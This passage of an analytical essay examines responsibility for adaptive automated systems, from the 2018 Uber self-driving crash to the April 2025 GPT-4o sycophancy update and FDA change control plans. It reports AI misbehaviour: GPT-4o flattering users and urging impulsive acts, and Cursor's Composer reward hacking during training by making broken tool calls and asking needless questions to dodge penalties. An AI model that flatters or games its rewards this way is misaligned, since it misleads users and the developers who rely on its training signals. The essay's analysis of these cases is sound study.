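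Accounts still differ on what Vasquez was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. At her sentencing, her lawyers said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports that Vasquez claims Uber told her to monitor the work chat continuously, while Uber claims that she was to do so only when she wasn't driving. If her version is right, Uber required her to watch the road and the chat at the same time. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

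### What Uber had switched off or left out

The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup turned both off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

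Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, arguing that a new tablet had made recording simpler, and the change let it put more cars on the road. The driver now had to look away occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she picked up a phone.

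Cameras inside the cars could have caught this, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Its workforce in Tempe numbered 254 at the time of the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager for its test programme.

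These facts weaken any claim that Uber could not have foreseen the accident. The company could not have predicted that Vasquez would look down at 9:58 that evening, but it knew that drivers used phones, and its training included practice with jaywalkers. As with the driver with epilepsy, that knowledge was enough to create a duty to prevent such an accident. Uber's managers did not fulfill that duty, a failure that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap.

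The technical obstacles could also be fixed. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequencies, given one system priority in braking, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Who answered for the death

Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk handled the case because local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

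Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. A settlement ends a claim without deciding it, so *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) overstates the outcome when it says that the law absolved Uber of all liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which models the responsibilities of everyone involved, describes the position better by listing Uber's disabled braking, limited monitoring of drivers and poor safety culture as "not tested".

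The investigators and the prosecutors also had different roles. Federal rules bar the NTSB from assigning fault or blame. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, oversight of drivers and measures against inattention as contributing causes. Its chair called the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. At the sentencing, a prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. But Uber's procedures required her to do four things: monitor the road and the system, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, report unusual events, and take over in an emergency.

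### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American coverage focused on the pilots. But ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, which Airbus already knew could happen, and the autopilot had handed control to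 the pilots in a confusing situation with little warning.

The overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine did not produce a moral crumple zone. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong apart from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had traced the overdoses to the manufacturer before the press covered them. Blame is more likely to settle on an operator when the accident is sudden and public, the machine did what its designers intended, and the operator appears to have had a chance to stop it. The Uber crash fits this description closely. Within days, television stations were replaying footage of Vasquez looking down, and Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

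But Vasquez was less helpless than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road, she knew that jaywalkers used it, and she would have had time to stop the car if she had been watching. It seems fair to blame her for looking away for long periods while supervising a two-tonne machine. The crumple zone explains why the blame stopped with her, even though Uber had reason to expect such a lapse and had removed most of the safeguards that would have made it harmless.

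### Tracking and tracing

Putting a person in the driver's seat does not by itself give that person enough control. The idea of *meaningful* human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a soldier who presses a button when a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), published less than three weeks before the crash, turned this idea into two conditions that designers can work with.

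Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It gave correct answers, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that spares a school fails the test if it would fire on the same children in a different building.

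The tracing condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person need not have been in control at the last moment, since responsibility can come from an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink. With machines, the responsible person can be someone other than the operator. A pilot should check that the cockpit will let them avoid a collision, but must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If the pilot did nothing wrong, responsibility may lie with the engineers and inspectors.

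Uber's car failed the tracking condition. The relevant reason was that one should not run into a person, even one who crosses in the wrong place. The software's predictions depended too much on crosswalks and on labels that kept changing, much as the husky program depended on snow. The emergency rule failed in a different way, because any human driver who can no longer avoid a pedestrian has a strong reason to hit her more slowly, and that reason had no effect on the car's braking.

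The car arguably did track the reasons of Uber's engineers, who wanted to avoid false alarms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers or lawmakers as well as operators, and they accept that people will disagree about which reasons matter. Here the disagreement is fairly easy to settle. Avoiding needless hard braking is a legitimate aim, partly because such braking can cause accidents, but Uber pursued it by relying on a driver whom it had left alone and rarely checked. One could also treat the car and driver as a single system, which would have tracked the right reasons if Vasquez had been paying attention. It failed to do so because it had no reliable way to keep her attentive.

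The tracing condition is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. The crash traces to Vasquez, who had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and who chose to look away. It also traces to the people who removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's braking. Since the condition requires only one person, a company could meet it by hiring somebody to sit in the car. Meeting it ensures that there is somebody to question, but doesn't determine how to divide responsibility among several people who each had some control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that control of an automated car may be spread among government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver.

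### When the car has changed since the driver's training

Both conditions become harder to satisfy when the system changes. For tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Test results soon go out of date, because an update that teaches the car to recognise jaywalkers may make it worse at recognising cyclists. The car therefore needs fresh tests after every significant change, including tests of things the old version did well.

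Tracing depends on what people understand, and their understanding can go out of date without their noticing. A driver might learn over several months that her car always brakes for people at the kerb. Then an update makes it wait a second longer. If the car hits someone while she waits for it to brake, responsibility traces more naturally to whoever approved the update without telling her. If the car had made the change itself overnight, with no review, responsibility would trace to whoever allowed this, but that person might know very little about what the car had learned.

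Improving the car can also make it more dangerous. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails, so if an update halves the number of mistakes, the supervisor may catch a smaller share of those that remain. To take invented numbers, if she caught 80% of 100 mistakes before the update, 20 got through. If she catches only 50% of 50 mistakes after it, 25 get through. In practice, the improvement may well outweigh the loss of attention, but a developer cannot assume that it will, and has to test the car and supervisor together.

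### How well people supervise machines

Experiments and accident reports give little reason to expect people to supervise automation well through long, uneventful periods. The NTSB reviewed studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation, and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, a problem called automation complacency. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system disengaged with an audible alert, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but she didn't keep looking for a danger that the car had given her no sign of.

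More alarms would not fully solve the problem. Chiodo and colleagues discuss an April 2025 case in which two men allegedly carried firearms through an AI security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The scanner flagged visitors, whom staff then searched by hand. Early reports blamed the staff, but the staff may have been tired and may have stopped trusting a machine that kept flagging harmless people. This explanation is plausible but unproven. It suggests why Uber's engineers feared false alarms, though giving the operator no alarm at all was a poor remedy.

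*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involve much weaker AI than today's. If the pattern holds, stronger AI will make useful human correction harder. But a supervisor who makes a system slightly worse in ordinary use may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

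People can also lose the skills they would need to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the drop is large. Elish describes a similar concern about the crew of Flight 447, two of whom had done most of their flying in highly automated planes.

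Whether supervisors feel responsible is a separate question, and they can feel in control when they are not. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* therefore combines questionnaires about drivers' sense of control with measurements of what they do. Drivers might feel most confident just when they have stopped checking, and a company that relied on the questionnaires alone could miss this.

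### Designs that can fail through no fault of the human

"Human in the loop" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of influence. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish them with an idea from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source. Here, the outside source is a person. A question counts as *real* only if the answer can lead the program to different outputs. Merely being able to stop the program does not count. This gives three types of design:

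- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions. The person can let it finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the program does its work and then asks one real question, and the person's answer is the final output.
- In involved interaction, the program can ask any number of real questions, and the person and program pass the work back and forth.

For example, a route planner might offer one route to accept or refuse, or several to choose from. It might also start from "I want to visit my sibling", ask about dates and luggage, and then suggest a train. Mathematically, a system with trivial monitoring computes a function that does not depend on the person. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which consults an oracle, here the person, once and returns its answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which may consult the oracle repeatedly.

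Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber car as trivial monitoring because Vasquez could interrupt the software but could not influence its reasoning. That is right about the software but understates her control over the car. She could have taken the wheel and steered or braked, which could have saved Herzberg. The classification reflects only the input the program required from her, which was none until the last moment.

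They then list five places where such designs fail: the AI itself, the process around it, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact is a failure of the process, since hardly anyone could react in time. One of the AI failures is "problematic evolution or self-adaptation", in which the machine changes in a way that makes the supervisor's role harder or impossible.

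The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris shows that a design can fail badly even when the people in it are trying to help. The cathedral's detection system, which did not use AI, sent a fire alert without the exact location. The employee who received it, unsupervised and on his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. One can fault some of these actions, but a better-designed system would not have depended on a new employee getting everything right.

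Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives a person more chances to notice problems and apply their own judgement. But the more often a person and a machine respond to each other, the harder it is to predict the result or to tell afterwards which of them caused it. Trivial monitoring makes it easy to name a responsible person, which may be part of its appeal to companies, but that person may have had little control.

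### Giving the supervisor a job that can be done

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without saying what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over when the machine fails, protect the dignity of those the system affects, slow it down, or take the blame. These roles need different people and different equipment. Someone who is there to slow the system down may need only the right to say "wait", but someone who must correct errors needs time, information, training and authority. The paper proposes that the law specify the role and regulate the person and machine as one system, rather than treat the person's presence as a safeguard in itself. The same reasoning applies to the EU's duty of human oversight for high-risk AI and to programmers who review code that AI has written.

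Uber gave Vasquez the job of correcting the car's errors but did not equip her to do it well, which left her mainly in a position to take the blame. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. These measures would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, but they would not be enough for a car whose behaviour changed from week to week. Its driver would also need to know what had changed, practise with the new version away from the public, and be able to refuse to take it out.

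## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: when users' ratings change the model

ChatGPT's users help to change the model through their reactions, but nobody gave them the job of supervising it. Rafaela Vasquez was in almost the opposite position, because she was supposed to supervise a car whose software she could not change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter its users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also fuelled users' anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

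OpenAI's engineers trained each new version of GPT-4o and decided when to release it, so ChatGPT was a retrained system, like Gboard, and did not rewrite itself. But it gave people advice about their lives, and about 500 million people used it each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

### How the ratings entered training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Engineers first train an existing model on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The engineers choose the signals and decide how much each one counts.

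The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone shows the chatbot a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total reward, the frank answer earns more, by 0.77 to 0.63. At four tenths, the flattering answer earns more, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer comes out ahead once approval counts for more than a third of the total. The company sets that share, as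 Cursor sets its rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions. OpenAI described its mistake similarly, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also examined the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results with those from the old version, people seemed to like the update. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

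The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they relied partly on the same buttons that had supplied the new reward signal. If training raises approval by making a model flatter people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

Expert testers at OpenAI spend time talking to each new model before release, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between their impressions and the good results with users. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

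Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more definite warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version that won the A/B tests, known internally as HH, had made people more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

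Whether the testers named the problem affects how much OpenAI is to blame. If they did, OpenAI released the model despite a specific warning. But even by its own account, OpenAI overlooked a risk it knew about. It admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Going back, and what changed afterwards

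Users recognised the flattery at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was quicker, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does.

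Reversing an update helps only if the earlier version was better. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. Nobody has established how much users' ratings contributed to the others.

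OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would take its testers' impressions more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

While training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o to free users, and 75% less often to paying users.

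Some users found the new model colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So users' approval could still influence the model through the company's business targets, even after engineers had corrected for flattery in training.

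Anthropic's model Claude is sometimes sycophantic too. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### How flattery affects the people who rate it

In this loop, people reward answers that please them, training makes such answers more common, and those answers then influence how people judge.

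Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the first and last steps in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person whom most readers had judged to be in the wrong, and saw either a flattering or a frank answer from an AI. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a frank chatbot. After these live chats, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% higher on average for being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

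This is a problem for any company that trains on ratings, because the people whose judgement had suffered gave the higher ratings. One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and nobody retrained a model on their ratings, so the experiments don't show how far the loop would go.

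Beliefs can also escalate within a single conversation, without any further training of the model. A chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, which Dohnány et al. call "bidirectional belief amplification". Restoring an older model would help here only if that model were less agreeable.

### Glickman and Sharot's experiments

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a bias from people to an AI and then to other people, in studies with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people viewed each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The researchers trained a neural network on the resulting 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people then judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer after giving their own,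 and could change their minds. The researchers also ran the experiment with people in place of the network.

Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so an unbiased judge would choose "more sad" 50% of the time.

| Stage | "More sad" answers, chain with AI | "More sad" answers, people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% (same answers) |
| Network, or second group of people, after learning from those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
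| New group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, while seeing the network's or the second group's answers | 56.3% on average, 61.4% in the final block | 51.5% on average |

The last row includes only the answers people gave *before* seeing the answer to the same set of faces, so they had learned to judge faces as sadder and were not just copying the network. In the chain of people, the small rise in the last row was not statistically significant.

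The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When a pattern is hard to learn, choosing the more common answer more often is an easy way to improve accuracy. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on correct labels after switching 3% of them, so that 53% were "more sad". The network's bias was just 3 percentage points. They then used random labels, again with 53% "more sad", and the network classified every set as "more sad". Ratings of personal advice are probably noisy too, since people disagree about what good advice is. But it would be rash to assume that a chatbot would show the same figures as a small network that classifies faces.

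People also deferred to the network, changing about 33% of their answers when it disagreed with them but only 11% when another person did. When the researchers told them that the network's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers in the final block was 55.3% instead of 61.4%.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, they overestimated it by 2.7 points on average, up from 0.6. An algorithm that was always right reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The biased and accurate algorithms influenced people equally by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In a third experiment, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures of financial managers, 85% of which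 showed white men. After briefly looking at these pictures, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%.

These results make it quite believable that the third step of the loop happens, even to people who think they are judging independently. They are weaker evidence of what happens after many rounds. The faces experiment went through the loop only once, with no second network trained on the new group's answers, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the learned bias lasts. People may partly recover when they work alone, since the first group, with no AI involved, went from 56.7% "more sad" answers in the first 25 sets to 51.9% in the rest. And if the AI is accurate, the same process improves people's judgement.

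### Retraining every five hours

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The code editor Cursor can now release a new version of Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks, every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). As with Tab, the company trains the model on users' reactions. It releases the new version if automatic tests show no serious loss of ability. At that rate, Cursor could have released 19 versions in the four days between the start of GPT-4o's faulty update and the start of its withdrawal.

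In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is a better measure than a thumbs-up, because a programmer usually finds out if code doesn't work. A chatbot's user may never find out that it was wrong to blame the other person for a quarrel.

Even so, Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. A broken call therefore avoided the negative reward that a failed task could earn, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

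The other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

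Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks harder to hide, because real users are less likely to tolerate tricks that would pass a benchmark, and each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible for tricks that annoy people, but a programmer who receives one sensible question has nothing to complain about. The decline in editing showed up only in figures that covered many users, which the company could see and individual programmers could not. With GPT-4o, the company's figures looked good, but users recognised the fault from individual answers. A developer therefore needs both aggregate figures and users' reports, and one that releases a version every five hours has little time to collect complaints before the next.

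### Do users share responsibility for what they teach?

Some users teach a model badly on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racist abuse from Twitter users within a day. Tay's website had advertised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft said it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse, and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users that exploited a vulnerability. The attackers knew that Tay learned from its users and wanted it to learn this, so blaming them seems fair. That does not excuse Microsoft, which had invited strangers to teach a chatbot that posted in public.

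Hardly anyone who clicked a thumbs-up in early 2025 meant to make ChatGPT flatter people, but there is a serious argument for holding such users partly responsible. If each user is excused because a single rating is too small to matter, then all of them are excused, even though their ratings together helped change the model. Few people would accept this reasoning from households that each pour a little waste into a river. Users also enjoy the flattery, while some of the harm falls on people who are more vulnerable to it. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), which concerns the people who write instructions for AI models, argues that sharing responsibility among developers, institutions and users does not dilute it, though the shares need not be equal.

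The best reply is that users cannot easily tell when they are rewarding flattery, whereas a household knows that it is pouring out waste. A person who clicks a thumbs-up is honestly reporting that they liked the answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that users and even developers struggle to recognise sycophancy in a single answer to a personal question, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare it with. The fault lies in a pattern across millions of answers, which users cannot see, and in the weight given to their ratings, which they do not set. Flattery may also impair the judgement they need to recognise it.

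Users have not consented to much either. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023 and analysed the feedback buttons. They found that the design encourages quick, individual feedback on how well the model performed, and discourages discussion among users. Feedback goes only from the user to the company. A user cannot use a thumbs-up to say "I enjoyed this, but don't say it to someone who is delusional." More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The sample came partly from forums for AI enthusiasts, so it may not represent everyone who gives feedback. People who never give feedback are still affected by the changes that other users' ratings make to the model.

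Leaving gives users less influence than they might expect. Someone who stops rating answers but keeps using the chatbot can still affect a launch decision, because OpenAI's A/B tests also measure patterns of use. If people who dislike flattery are the first to leave altogether, the remaining ratings will favour it more strongly. Those who have come to treat the chatbot as a friend may find it hardest to leave, even if they would benefit most from doing so.

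Companies also have an interest in passing responsibility to users. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that developers' rules often give users duties they are poorly equipped to carry out, for example by making a person who seeks help with self-harm responsible for the harmful answer. American law may also favour reliance on users' ratings. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) suggests that a company's immunity for other people's content may cover ratings it did not direct.

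In the case of ordinary users, the reply seems stronger than the argument for shared blame. Like the conference guests who kept calling lifts to one floor, these users helped to cause the outcome but had no duty to guard against it. OpenAI set the goal, chose and weighted the feedback, ran the tests, approved the release and could reverse it. A week after the release, the company accepted this, writing of users' feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

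Users still have a duty not to sabotage a model that other people rely on, and perhaps a weaker duty to report serious faults, as many did that April. Their duties would grow if they had more power. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. If users could see how much their approval counted and vote to change it, those who knowingly voted for more flattery would share responsibility for the result.

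## Medical software allowed to change after approval

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release the flattering version of GPT-4o. Companies that sell medical software in the United States usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put a product on the market and to make any later change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let them get permission for some changes in advance. The manufacturer's application includes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and the tests that each must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

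### Why regulators wanted software to stand still

A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same input until someone installs a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from the cases it processes in use. Approval depends on tests, so it suits locked algorithms better. If the software keeps learning, the test results soon go out of date, as in Matthias's example of the lift. Software that found 90% of the cancers in a set of scans might find only 87% after learning from a month of patients, or find more cancers in men and fewer in women.

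When medical software misses a cancer, the patient may not find out for a year. Until then the miss looks like a correct result, and an adaptive algorithm could learn from it as if it were one.

Locked software can get worse at its job because hospitals buy new scanners, treatments change, and patients may come to differ from those in the training data. A manufacturer that has found a fix must apply for permission and wait, sometimes for more than a year, while doctors keep using the worse version.

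The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019 to avoid this problem, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency's guidance for AI devices, sets out the details. An August 2025 version with the same title keeps the plan's three parts and covers the same routes to market. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) for agencies that want to adopt such plans. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance.

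### The three parts of a plan

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, gives the reason for it, and states how well the device should perform afterwards. The FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few changes and to make each one specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark for every test in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record this and not release the change.
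- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together. Changes that look beneficial separately can do harm in combination, as OpenAI suspected had happened with GPT-4o.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). The manufacturer also had to show that the update did no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients.

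### Which changes need a new application

A plan can cover better performance through retraining, new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and some changes for particular groups of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including these three:

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
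|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, if it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |

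In the monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model to detect instability and finds that the model can now also predict it. The plan contains no test of prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise this improvement.

The guidance is only advice, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan is usually breaking the law. The device then generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order. Rewriting the plan generally requires another application.

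### Manual, automatic and local updates

Manufacturers must state in the plan whether a person takes part in each update. In a manual update, someone reviews the results, approves the release or takes some other necessary step. In an automatic update, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, the software modifies itself. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on how far the software can change and discuss the plan with FDA staff before they apply. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

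Probably no authorised device yet learns continuously without a person releasing each update. When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were locked. Fibresolve is a locked device that its manufacturer updates. An official in the FDA's January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, confirmed that the guidance covers continuous learning but named no device that does it. A device authorised since then could be an exception, and the published figures on plans do not separate automatic updates from manual ones.

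Few devices have a predetermined change control plan of any kind. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a study in JAMA Health Forum, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* gives a total of about 107, which may include devices without AI. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One barrier may be that manufacturers have to know which changes they will want before they have sold any devices.

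A plan must also specify whether a change will be global, applied identically to every copy of the device, or local, adapting some copies to a particular hospital or patient. For a local change, it must specify which local conditions justify the change.

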